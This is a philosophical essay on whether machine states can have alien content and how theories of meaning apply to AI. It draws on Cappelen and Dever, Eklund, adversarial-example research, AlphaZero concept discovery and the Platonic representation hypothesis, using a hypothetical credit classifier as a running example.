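The comparison answers the worry about an endless series of interpreters, but it works best if one interpretation explains the behaviour better than the others. The two interpretations of "Canberra" predicted the same answers. We chose between them by asking what *we* would believe and want in the chatbot's place, a standard that refers to people even if no person applies it.

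Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, accepts that what someone believes depends partly on interpretation. On some theories, colours depend partly on how perceivers respond to objects, yet a tomato stays red when nobody is looking at it. If the beliefs we attribute to each other are similar, a chatbot could have beliefs when nobody is interpreting it, though which beliefs it had would depend partly on how people make sense of behaviour. Relying on human interpretation in this way may favour contents that people can recognise. Lewis recorded Karl's beliefs in sentences of our language or Karl's, but Chalmers thinks a record of a machine's attitudes might need to include propositions that neither language can express.

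## Could a machine's states have contents that no human concept matches?

Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for content that humans don't or can't express, such as a proposition that no human language can state. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and GPS records. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system.

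The factor might be a disease that nobody has detected. This is the mildest case, because people could give the disease a name. The factor might instead cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that researchers would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for. They would still know that the system was sorting things into a category, as English predicates do.

In Cappelen and Dever's most extreme case, a map-making system that is free to redesign its own maps might adopt a non-Euclidean geometry, merge spatial, temporal and political relations, and make each symbol's significance depend on all the others. No part of such a map would work like a name or a predicate, and people might not recognise it as a map.

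Even a model's English sentences could have alien content. GPT-3's sentences, if they mean anything, could express constraints on probabilities instead of conditions under which something is true. Inherited reference gives a reason to doubt this. If a model's words continue the use that people made of them, its sentences will usually mean what they would mean if a person wrote them. Alien content is more likely in a model's activations, because no convention settles what they mean.

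### Can there be content that nobody could translate?

Davidson's method of radical interpretation suggests an objection. An interpreter works out what speakers mean by matching their sentences with sentences in the interpreter's own language. Perhaps this method always yields some translation when there is anything to translate. If so, we can express every content.

Cappelen and Dever give two replies. An interpreter might recognise that a system is sorting objects intelligently but have no category that sorts them the same way. The interpreter might also be unable to start, since the method involves looking for beliefs, desires, rational action or knowledge, and a system could have contents without any of these.

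The reply about missing beliefs and desires is more plausible for a data-mining program than for a coding agent, whose behaviour is hard to explain without goals. The reply about sorting applies to both, but it requires a way to tell an unfamiliar category from an arbitrary one. One way could be to check whether acting on the system's categories brings success. If doctors acted on whatever the data-mining system marked and people began to live longer, it would be hard to maintain that the marks were random, even if nobody could say what the marked things had in common.

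### Languages with a different structure

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, uses "alien" more narrowly, for languages whose sentences consist of unfamiliar kinds of parts, or which describe the world without using anything that is true or false. A word for a strange category isn't enough to make a language alien in this sense, because the word is still a predicate and the language may have the same structure as English.

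Clear examples of such contents are hard to find. In a language where writing two names side by side means that they name the same person, "Socrates Plato" is a sentence, but it only means that Socrates is Plato, which English can express too. Eklund also discusses a language devised by Agustín Rayo, in which every symbol is of the same kind and whole strings correspond to sets of possible worlds, or ways things could be. This correspondence may not be enough to make the strings represent anything. Even if it is, the language may be less strange than it looks.

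Eklund considers a test based on how a speaker thinks. If anyone using "Socrates Plato" would have to think it in the form "Socrates is identical to Plato", the difference is superficial. Eklund isn't sure this is the right test. If it is, interpretability research could help apply it to a machine by showing how the model's internal states are structured when it processes a sentence.

Eklund connects this with an argument by Gabe Dupre, who follows Noam Chomsky in thinking that people learn language using innate structures specific to it. Deep learning systems use general learning methods instead, so a model's sentences might look like English but lack its semantic structure. Eklund treats this as speculation, because a general learner could still learn English's actual structure. A language that machines developed for themselves would be a better candidate for an alien language. Eklund believes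 alien languages are possible mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing, which gives no reason to think that any existing machine uses one.

### Wrong about risk, or right about something else?

Machines are more likely to have strange categories than strange grammars, but a strange category can be hard to distinguish from a familiar one applied badly. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to label applicants "high risk" (*H*), meaning that their debts exceed half their income. Nobody in the training data has more than ten bank accounts (*A*). The classifier gets every training case right, but it reverses its answer for anyone with more than ten accounts. Its labels match another category, *G*, which applies when exactly one of *H* and *A* does.

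| Applicant | *H* | *A* | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts 80% of income, 3 accounts | Yes | No | High risk |
| Debts 20% of income, 3 accounts | No | No | Low risk |
| Debts 80% of income, 12 accounts | Yes | Yes | Low risk |
| Lucie: debts 20% of income, 12 accounts | No | Yes | High risk |

The classifier is wrong about Lucie if "high risk" on its screen means *H*, but if it means *G*, the classifier is right about her and never makes a mistake. That perfect record is a poor reason to choose *G*, just as it is a poor reason to interpret the frog's state as meaning "flies or bees". The rewards in training are no reason to choose *H* either, because tracking *G* would have earned the same rewards. The bank's purpose is a reason to choose *H*, if purposes like that can determine content.

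Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about scientific evidence. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We take this as evidence that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any we first observe after *t* will be blue.

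It is tempting to answer that "grue" is a more complicated word, because its definition mentions two colours and a time. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts Goodman's reply that someone who began with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a time to define "green". The classifier's two categories are symmetrical in the same way:

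*G* = exactly one of *H* and *A*,

*H* = exactly one of *G* and *A*.

To us, *G* is high risk with an exception. To a system that started with *G*, high risk would be *G* with an exception.

David Lewis's idea that natural properties make better referents would favour green over grue. Lewis thought naturalness was objective. The perfectly natural properties are the ones that fundamental physics aims to find, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms have to be. This standard would apply to machines as it does to people, but it gives only weak support to *H*. A definition of debt and income in terms of physics would be enormously long, and adding the exception about bank accounts would lengthen it only slightly.

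Lewis's standard does not always favour familiar contents. If a single physical process explains why people in the community are dying younger, the category the data-mining system found could be more natural than "disease".

Quine explained our preference for green by evolution. As Buckner describes his view, some similarities stand out to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. On this account, a machine's design and training could give it its own standard of naturalness, and it would be a mistake to interpret the machine by ours. Researchers could look for that standard by retraining the classifier on a few corrected cases like Lucie's. If it quickly stopped reversing its answer for everyone with many accounts, then *H* was probably the easier category for it to learn. If it corrected only those few cases, *G* may have been easier. We would still need a theory of content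 to infer what a machine's states mean from what it learns easily.

### Patterns that people can't see

Some image classifiers seem to rely on similarities that people don't notice. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network misclassify it. In one case, a change invisible to people led a network to label a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often exploit real patterns in the data. Let *y* be 1 for pictures of dogs and −1 for pictures of cats, and let a feature *f* assign a number to each picture *x*. The feature is useful if

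average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0,

so that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of [lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that isn't robust helps to classify ordinary pictures, but tiny alterations can reverse it.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

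| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always replaced by the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The last row is striking because everything a person could see in those training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon", since nothing in ordinary training favours the features people can see.

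This is strong evidence that networks use information that people don't, but using unfamiliar information is different from having unfamiliar content. On a theory like Millikan's, a state that detects cats using a pattern people can't see could still represent cats, while on a theory like Neander's, it might represent the pattern.

### Signal or artefact?

A pattern can also be useful without belonging to the things in the picture. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flares, which carry information about where the light was but are partly products of the camera. Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably set off a migraine aura. The aura was a perfect sign of that forest but not a feature of it. But a pattern isn't an artefact just because we can't perceive it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and some birds can see contrasts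 in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

Buckner suggests checking whether several learning methods find the same feature, and whether intervening on it changes anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues ran a version of the first check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made datasets containing either the robust or the non-robust features of pictures, and trained networks on them with four methods. On CIFAR-10, training on robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with natural pictures. With non-robust features, that figure fell to 31% for the least successful method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. That makes them resemble lens flares, though they do help to classify ordinary pictures.

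Other explanations give less reason to posit alien content. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the effect to superposition, the overlap of a network's features, which lets an adversarial input activate many of them at once. "Gibbon" might then result from interference among individually familiar features. This explanation is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust. Training the network to resist attacks made it drop exactly the non-robust features, leaving fewer to overlap.

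*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled with ones that people can recognise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. A network's strange answer to an altered picture is therefore weak evidence that it has a concept humans lack. The experiment with relabelled pictures is much better evidence, because the unfamiliar patterns there helped networks give the right answers.

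### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people lacked, without deciding in advance what these might be. They kept only concepts that were new and teachable. Roughly, a concept was new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and teachable if another network could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters tried chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on further puzzles.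 All four had won world championship titles of some kind, according to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can have useful concepts that people didn't have. But Schut and colleagues selected the concepts for being teachable, so any that people couldn't learn would probably never have reached the grandmasters. Their study therefore supports alien content in the sense of content that nobody had yet expressed, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could have content that people are unable to express.

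The grandmasters also may not have learned AlphaZero's own concepts. Only four players took part, and practice may account for some of their improvement. Any set of puzzles also fits more than one concept, just as the bank's training cases fitted both *H* and *G*. A grandmaster might have learned a slightly different concept that recommends the same moves in those puzzles but is closer to concepts chess players already had.

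### Are models becoming more alike?

Contents that match no human concept might disappear as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which items they represent as close together. If people's concepts also reflect that reality, machines' concepts might come to match ours.

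One measure of agreement uses *n* pictures with captions. For each picture *i*, researchers list the *k* pictures nearest to it in a vision model, *V*(*i*), and the *k* captions nearest to its caption in a language model, *T*(*i*). The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*V*(*i*) ∩ *T*(*i*)| / *k*.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this score depends heavily on the number of pictures in the collection. With 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, one pair of models scored 0.135, so a little over one neighbour in ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. It stayed stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the collection. Two vision models still agreed with each other in the larger collection, even about the closest neighbours.

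Koepke and colleagues use pictures of cars to explain the drop. In a small collection, both models may have the same car as their nearest match because nothing is closer. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the members of each differently. They also found that the earlier trend of more capable language models agreeing better with vision models does not hold for recent ones.

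Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many measures of overall similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the items to see what scores chance would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

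You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the local and global measures in this comparison differed in more than scale. The local measure used only which items are neighbours, while the global ones depended on quantities such as distances. For a fairer comparison, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links and checked whether two models produced the same links. They found convergence at this global scale too, but much less when the lengths of the links also had to match. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also finds some convergence among models that predict how scenes change, within limits that depend on their architecture.

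These results make it unlikely that capable models divide up the world in completely unrelated ways. Models could still draw many unfamiliar distinctions within familiar categories, such as which cars are alike. Agreement among models also doesn't show that they agree with people. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks learning the same non-robust features. If so, networks can converge on features that people don't see.

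Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen as machines surpass us. They cite the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have reflected a pattern that people hadn't thought of. But a machine could also win without new concepts, by applying familiar ones more accurately or by calculating further ahead.

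### Finding a near match

If a machine does have alien contents, people may still be able to deal with them. Cappelen and Dever call one approach bridging, which means finding a human content that is close enough to the machine's. People already do this with each other. Gottlob Frege doubted that two speakers ever attach exactly the same sense to a name, but thought they could communicate if the senses they attached were similar. Contents can also overlap, as when a verbal description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows.

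Contents that neither resemble each other nor overlap can still be connected through the roles they play. "Ouch" expresses pain and isn't true or false, whereas "I am in pain" reports the pain and can be either. The two have different kinds of content, but someone who treats the first as if it were the second will usually respond in the right way. Similarly, doctors might treat the data-mining system's mark as a warning that a patient is in danger. That could be enough to decide whom to examine first, even if the mark expressed something quite different.

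Translating a machine's content into a human concept can fail without anyone noticing. If the classifier's label means *G*, reading it as "high risk" works for everyone with up to ten accounts but gives the wrong result for Lucie, who has more. To rely on a near match, the bank needs some idea of where the two contents differ.

### Learning the machine's concept

Cappelen and Dever call the other approach integration, in which people acquire the alien content themselves. The easiest method is to stipulate that a new word, "gloobish", means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This tells us very little about that content. Someone who knows no Greek could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would understand Homer no better.

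Hewitt and colleagues propose a more useful way of coining words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that word. They taught a model words for the human concepts of response length and variety among responses, and people could then control its answers by using these words in requests. They also made a word for what the model itself treats as a good response. They argue that a new label discourages researchers from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as the nearest human one. For example, OpenAI researchers named a unit in one network the "sentiment neuron", but what it responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

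Words like these can be combined with ordinary language, so they are much more useful than "gloobish". But a person can use a word to control a model without sharing its content. Someone who knows only that the word stands for "whatever the model treats as good" has made the same kind of stipulation as before. To go beyond stipulation, people would have to study the responses the word produces and learn to recognise for themselves what those responses have in common.

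Cappelen and Dever think that a deeper kind of deference could make the alien content part of our own language, though they see this as only one possible way to integrate it. Most of us defer to experts about beeches, but "beech" doesn't mean "whatever experts call a beech". Deference helps to determine that the word means beeches, but isn't part of that meaning. If "gloobish" worked like this and the system picked out a property *P*, the word would mean *P*. The birds and the patients could then be gloobish even in a world where nobody ever built the system, because they could still have *P*. On the stipulated meaning, nothing in that world would be gloobish, because there would be no system to pick anything out.

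It is unclear whether people can defer to machines in this way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more about the subject, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that AI systems are suitable objects of respect or have knowledge in our sense. This may not be a serious obstacle, since deference about beeches seems to depend on speakers' willingness to accept correction. A chess player can let AlphaZero correct a judgement about a position without any particular attitude towards it.

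A more serious requirement is that the machine's state must have a definite content to pass on. If nothing determines whether the classifier's label means *H* or *G*, a word we introduce by deferring to the classifier will be just as indeterminate. How people could acquire an alien content also depends on how the machine's state gets that content. If the content comes from causal interaction with other users of the machine's language, people might acquire it by interacting with the machines for long enough. If it comes from conventions of truthfulness and trust, acquiring it would be much harder, because the machines may not be able to take part in such conventions with us.

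## Do theories of meaning built for humans have to be rebuilt for machines?

Philosophers developed their theories of convention, intention and deference with human speakers in mind, and each fits machines badly in some respect. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever respond by keeping the externalist theories and removing whatever applies only to people. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they consider whether quite different kinds of facts could give machines' states their contents. A sceptic would instead conclude from the poor fit that machines' states have no content.

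### Removing what is peculiar to humans

Cappelen and Dever think externalism is the right approach to AI, but that its familiar versions include details of human life that a general theory doesn't need. They propose replacing those details with something more widely applicable. They try this on SmartCredit, which in this version of the example outputs the words "high risk" when Lucie applies for a mortgage. For the output to mean that Lucie is high risk, the words must stand for a property, something must make the output about Lucie, and the output must apply the property to her.

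To explain how the output picks out a property, they start from Kripke's view that samples of the metal fix the reference of "gold". In the human case, someone sees the samples and intends to name what they are made of. SmartCredit does neither, but its training can still tie an output to instances of a property. If its programmers trained it to output "high risk" for borrowers who were in fact high risk, that history could give the words their meaning, and nobody would have to find anything like a definition of risk in the network's weights.

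Kripke's account tolerates a few bad samples, since some fool's gold in the original pile would not change what "gold" means. But if prejudiced assessors supplied SmartCredit's samples, the main thing those borrowers share could be that the assessors distrusted them. Even perfect samples can fit more than one property, as they did for the bank's classifier that reversed its answer for anyone with more than ten accounts. The programmers could reply that they took "high risk" from English, where it already had a meaning. That is a good reply, but it implies that their word fixes much of the meaning that training was supposed to fix.

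For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt the theory of mental files. A mental file is a store of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. It refers to whatever the thinker gets the information from, so a file full of mistakes about Lucie can still be about her. People get their information by seeing, remembering and hearing about things. SmartCredit instead receives data from Lucie's finances and social media accounts, and on a more general version of the theory, that can be the right kind of link for reference.

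Suppose a clerical error fills most of Lucie's application with another woman's records. If a file refers to the main source of its information, SmartCredit's output is about the other woman and may well be true of her, and the bank's mistake was to apply it to Lucie. If the name on the application form determines whom the output is about, the output is about Lucie and may be false. Lucie has a complaint either way, but she can complain that SmartCredit got her wrong only in the second case.

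The output also has to apply the property to Lucie, because "Lucie" and "high risk" could just be two items on a list. Some philosophers hold that a thinker turns such a list into a claim by performing an act, sorting Lucie with the things that are high risk. This is a problem if programs can't perform acts. Cappelen and Dever therefore draw on teleosemantics to replace the act with a function. Roughly, the output applies "high risk" to Lucie because the system's function is to sort applicants in this way. This is probably the easiest of the three adaptations to accept, since banks build such systems to sort applicants. It also relies most openly on what people want from the system.

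### What the bank owes Lucie

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. A list of SmartCredit's weights would be accurate but of no use to Lucie. She could understand that the system judged her high risk, but that explanation is correct only if the output means that she is high risk. Cappelen and Dever point out that most work on explainable AI takes such human contents for granted. In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of their book, Mścisławski (2022) says their analysis ranges from Kripke's work to a critique of the explainable AI movement.

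The classifier with the exception about accounts shows how a wrong explanation could do harm. Lucie's debts were only 20% of her income, but she had 12 accounts. If the bank told her that her debts were too high, she could pay them all off and still be rated "high risk", whereas closing two accounts would have changed the result. But the bank can give her that advice if it knows how the classifier works, even if it doesn't know what the label means. It would need to know what the label means to properly answer a different complaint, that the system made a false claim about her.

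In his *Philosophical Quarterly* review, Nikhil Mahant says the book's essential premise is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. The book's task is then to explain how they have those contents. A critic can object that the outputs may seem to have these contents without having them. Eklund notes that we could explain the appearance away by saying that it is merely convenient to treat AI systems as if they had contents.

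Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that theories of content are too narrow. Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Donald Davidson, is already a problem for any theory that requires an evolutionary history. He is imaginary, but a theory about what content requires should hold in every possible case. He may even be the better example, since he is so similar to us that it is hard to deny that he thinks. This is a fair criticism of using AI as a counterexample, although it won't persuade anyone who already denies that Swampman has thoughts. It also doesn't answer Lucie's question, because showing that existing theories are too narrow doesn't tell us what SmartCredit's output means.

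### Could meaning work differently for machines?

The second strategy starts from the claim that metasemantic facts are contingent, meaning that whatever gives our words their meanings might not have done so. Cappelen and Dever observe that the classic arguments for externalism rely on how we happen to use language. We let a name's history outweigh a speaker's beliefs, and we accept correction from experts, as Burge's patient did about arthritis. If people ignored the history of names and refused such corrections, those arguments would fail, and an internalist theory would fit their language.

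Eklund replies that externalism could still be a necessary truth, since perhaps no creature can have thoughts or meaningful symbols without the right relations to its environment. Once it has those relations, facts inside it might determine which of its symbols have the same meaning. On this view, a community that used "water" for anything matching a certain description would differ from us in how its words get their reference, but its words would still need the environment to have any meaning. Eklund accepts that it may be contingent which externalist theory is true of a given language, and that machines might need a different one from ours. That concession is enough for the second strategy, which doesn't require machines to be free of external influences.

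This kind of variation could also exist among people. Cappelen and Dever suggest that names might get their contents in one way and moral words in another, or that a name might work differently in a report of someone's beliefs. English could get its meaning from different facts than the programming language C++ does. What "this" refers to might depend on intentions for some speakers and on the structure of the conversation for others.

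If the facts that give states their content can vary between kinds of system, we have particular reason to expect them to differ in machines. A theory based on communicative intentions needs changing if AI systems have no intentions, as does one based on perception and action for a system that has neither. We might replace perception with data input and action with data output, but Cappelen and Dever warn that a single theory may not cover both humans and machines. They compare this to David Lewis's discussion of pain, in which quite different physical facts might put humans and Martians in pain.

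Their example for language models is GPT-3, which learned partly from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. We could say that the conventions of English give "snow is white" its meaning in GPT-3's output. But they suggest that the algorithms that extract and store text from websites might help determine what GPT-3 means by the sentence, perhaps in a way we can't fully understand.

It is hard to see how archiving methods could help determine what a model's words mean. Suppose the archiving software ignores strikethrough formatting, so that sentences writers have crossed out look like ones they endorse. A model trained on the archive might then repeat mistakes the writers had corrected. The natural conclusion is that the archive gave the model bad information, not that it changed the meaning of the model's words. Archiving methods influence what a model prints, but so does the electricity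 supply. To count one of these influences as helping to determine meaning, we need a reason that doesn't apply to all of them.

This proposal is about how GPT-3's words get their content, and doesn't imply that the content is alien. "Snow is white" could mean that snow is white, even if web archiving helps to give it that meaning. Conversely, a system might use a word for a category that no human language can express, but get the word's reference from samples, as people did with "gold".

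Cappelen and Dever develop externalism further in "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs", a chapter in *Communicating with AI* (2026), edited by Cappelen and Rachel Sterken.

### The pet rock

If machines can have their own metasemantics, why can't anything else? Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, belongs to no chain of uses, and can't sensibly be interpreted as saying this. Alex replies that Beth is relying on theories about humans. According to Alex, what a rock says depends on where its quartz crystals are, and a cluster on the upper left means that the rock is saying it's snowing.

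Alex's reply is unconvincing, but Beth can't reject it just because crystals don't give human words their meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking first what contents are, and then what could produce them. They use recessions as an analogy. In our economies, we might recognise a recession by high unemployment or stagnant wages. A recession is a kind of slowdown in economic growth, so creatures with no jobs, banks or money could still have one if their bartering changed in certain ways. But all of them needing haircuts could not be a recession, however unusual their economy.

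Similarly, if contents are conditions under which something is true, then whatever gives a state its content has to explain why the state has one such condition rather than another. A system's different reactions to different situations might provide a basis for this. The crystals have no such reactions, because they stay where they are whether or not it snows.

This answers Alex, but a slightly different rock would be a harder case. Suppose its crystals turned cloudy whenever it snowed. The rock would react to the right situations, but like smoke, it could never be wrong, even if a freezer made the crystals cloudy in summer. So a proposed metasemantics has to explain error as well as differences in truth conditions. The archiving proposal does badly on both. The software stores "snow is white" and "snow is black" in the same way, so the proposal can't explain why one is true and the other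 false without appealing to the people who wrote the pages.

### What contents are for

That first answer depends on knowing what kind of thing contents are. If a machine's contents are also alien, they may not be truth conditions. In that case, Cappelen and Dever propose looking at what contents are *for*. Metasemantics is the study of which facts give a word its content, and they call their proposal meta-metasemantics because it addresses why those facts do so and not others.

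Metasemantics might explain that the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because he is at the start of a chain of uses. A further question is why the chain should matter more than the descriptions speakers have in mind. One answer is that we use names to pass on and build up knowledge about distant things that we track imperfectly, and the chain makes names better at this. If Luke's "Peano" had referred to whoever fitted his description, a friend who told him "Peano didn't prove that" would have changed the subject instead of correcting him.

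Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to an imaginary AI system that helps guide the global economy. Someone tells us that its outputs have alien contents, which are probability distributions over strategies for certain games. For example, an output might give a probability of 0.7 to matching another player's move and 0.3 to ignoring it. The evidence is that the system plays simulated games, internally and against other AI systems, and that major stock indices typically react to its outputs in certain ways.

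Even if these facts connect each output with a particular distribution, we still have to explain why the distribution is the output's content and not just something mathematicians can associate with it. Cappelen and Dever answer that the point of contents is to let us assess actions, and transitions between states, as rational or not. The system doesn't act or revise beliefs as people do, but we can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it arranges its internal states to spot opportunities for doing so. If we make the best sense of the system as something we can assess in these ways by treating the distributions as contents, we have a reason to call them contents.

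This improves considerably on Alex's crystals, because it requires contents to play some role. But being open to assessment can't be enough. We can assess how well a bridge carries traffic, and use the forces in its cables to explain why it does well or badly, without thinking that the cables represent anything. The distributions need to explain something that a plain description of the computation would miss, such as why many different internal changes all count as improvements to the same strategy. We can't tell from the example as described whether they do.

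Cappelen and Dever think this approach also bears on AI safety. If a machine has no concept of harm, we can't simply instruct it not to harm people, since that instruction uses our concept. We might instead check whether one of its own concepts gets its content from facts about human flourishing, and what role the difference between flourishing and not flourishing plays for us. Such a concept could be a useful substitute for the concept of harm, although the two might still apply to different cases in unfamiliar situations.

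### Do human purposes come back in?

We know how to assess the economy-guiding system because people designed it to guide *our* economy. This is uncomfortably close to Iwan Williams's deployment functions, which come from what people use a system for. If our purposes help determine what the system's outputs mean, a sceptic can call their contents derived. Our purposes might instead only help us find contents that the system has anyway. But then something else has to make those contents the right ones, and the example doesn't supply it.

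Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the role contents play for us depends on what kind of creature we are. We perceive things, follow particular objects over time and exchange information with one another. The less a machine resembles us in these respects, the less we can learn about its contents from the purposes contents serve for us. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more optimistic about understanding lions, which are quite like us, than about understanding the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which shares no obvious goals with people.

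AI systems differ from us in some ways that lions don't, but we built them to be useful to us, so they can do things like classify images that contain stop signs. Cappelen and Dever describe them as "fundamentally different, but not alien", though they were writing about systems that they assumed had nothing like desires. Today's coding agents are easier to assess in familiar ways. A main purpose of attributing contents to people is to explain and evaluate their actions, so these agents give us less reason to look for an entirely new purpose for attributing contents to machines.

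If even the purpose of contents had no counterpart in some machine, Cappelen and Dever would move to a more abstract level. For example, contents might be for explaining action, and the machine might not act. We could then ask what role action plays in our lives and look for something in the machine with a similar role. They see no limit in principle to how many times we might have to do this.

Eklund thinks this endless series is a sign that something has gone wrong. If metasemantics is about what determines meaning, each further level has to determine the one below it, and many philosophers hold that such chains of dependence can't go on forever. Eklund instead proposes a single general metasemantics that covers every possible language, with more specific theories for particular ones. The general theory doesn't make the specific ones true, any more than "all metals expand when heated" makes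 it true that copper does. Eklund suggests that Williamson's principle about maximising knowledge, which Cappelen and Dever treat as meta-metasemantic, may instead be a general principle of this kind.

Cappelen and Dever consider a similar possibility in a footnote, and doubt that the issue is much more than terminological. In another, they allow that meta-metasemantics might only spell out further conditions for a metasemantic claim, such as that causal chains fix reference *among creatures who use names to share information*. If so, it adds no further level of facts that would itself need explaining, and the regress is not very worrying. But this makes the two strategies more alike, because a general theory that explains why causal chains matter for us and simulated games matter for the economic system is the kind of theory that *Making AI Intelligible* was looking for. Whether we describe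 the machine's metasemantics as alien then depends on how much of that theory applies to both us and the machine.

### Using more than one theory

Cappelen and Dever give a pluralist account of SmartCredit, using causal history to explain what "high risk" means, sources of information to explain what "Lucie" refers to, and functions to explain how the two are joined. Mixing theories in this way need not be arbitrary, since human words such as "and" and "gold" also seem to get their meanings in different ways.

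A bolder pluralism applies several theories to the same output, because people have different reasons for asking what it means. An engineer who wants to know why SmartCredit keeps refusing safe borrowers may learn most by treating its output as representing what the assessors would have decided, since training rewarded agreement with them. A regulator checking whether the bank treated Lucie fairly needs the content the bank acted on, which is that she was unlikely to repay. The same output can then be correct for the engineer's purpose and false for the regulator's.

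Pluralism is attractive, but it doesn't let anyone attribute a content for one purpose and then rely on it for another. If the bank argues that its output concerns repayment because that is how the bank uses it, it can't then infer that training taught the network to track repayment. Pluralism also needs a limit, or Alex could claim an explanatory need that only talking rocks can meet. A reasonable limit is that each attribution of content must help us explain or predict something better than we could without it. Attributing content to the crystals doesn't meet this standard, because we learn nothing more about the rock or the weather from knowing what Alex thinks the rock is saying.

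### What if there is only evidence?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever include a dialogue with Alfred, a sceptic who thinks AI has no need of philosophers. They later discuss a more specific objection, that AI outputs have no content and are just evidence. A doctor can use a rash as evidence of measles without thinking that the rash has content. Suppose a bank runs a trial in which it lends to everyone, and 30% of the people SmartCredit labels "high risk" fail to repay, compared with 3% of the others. The bank could use the label to make decisions even if the label had no content.

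This seems a real option for SmartCredit, which prints the same few labels again and again. The bank would have to stop claiming that the system had judged Lucie and instead tell her that people with her label often fail to repay. She could object that the label is weak evidence about her, but not that it is false. Some people would consider this a more honest description of the decision.

The option works less well for chatbots. Many of their sentences are new and so have no track record. A user could check how often a chatbot's answers about geography are correct, but counting an answer as correct already treats it as having content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that readers only pretend that the sentences mean something. But readers learn more from some pretences than from others, and an account of which pretence is right would have to explain much of what a theory of content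 explains.

The reason a theory of meaning requires a human feature determines whether we should change the theory to fit machines or conclude that machines fail its test. Kripke required an intention in order to separate old uses of a name from new ones, so if training and context can do that, it is reasonable to let them replace the intention. But if assertion requires speakers to answer for what they have said, a theory that dropped this requirement would no longer be about assertion.
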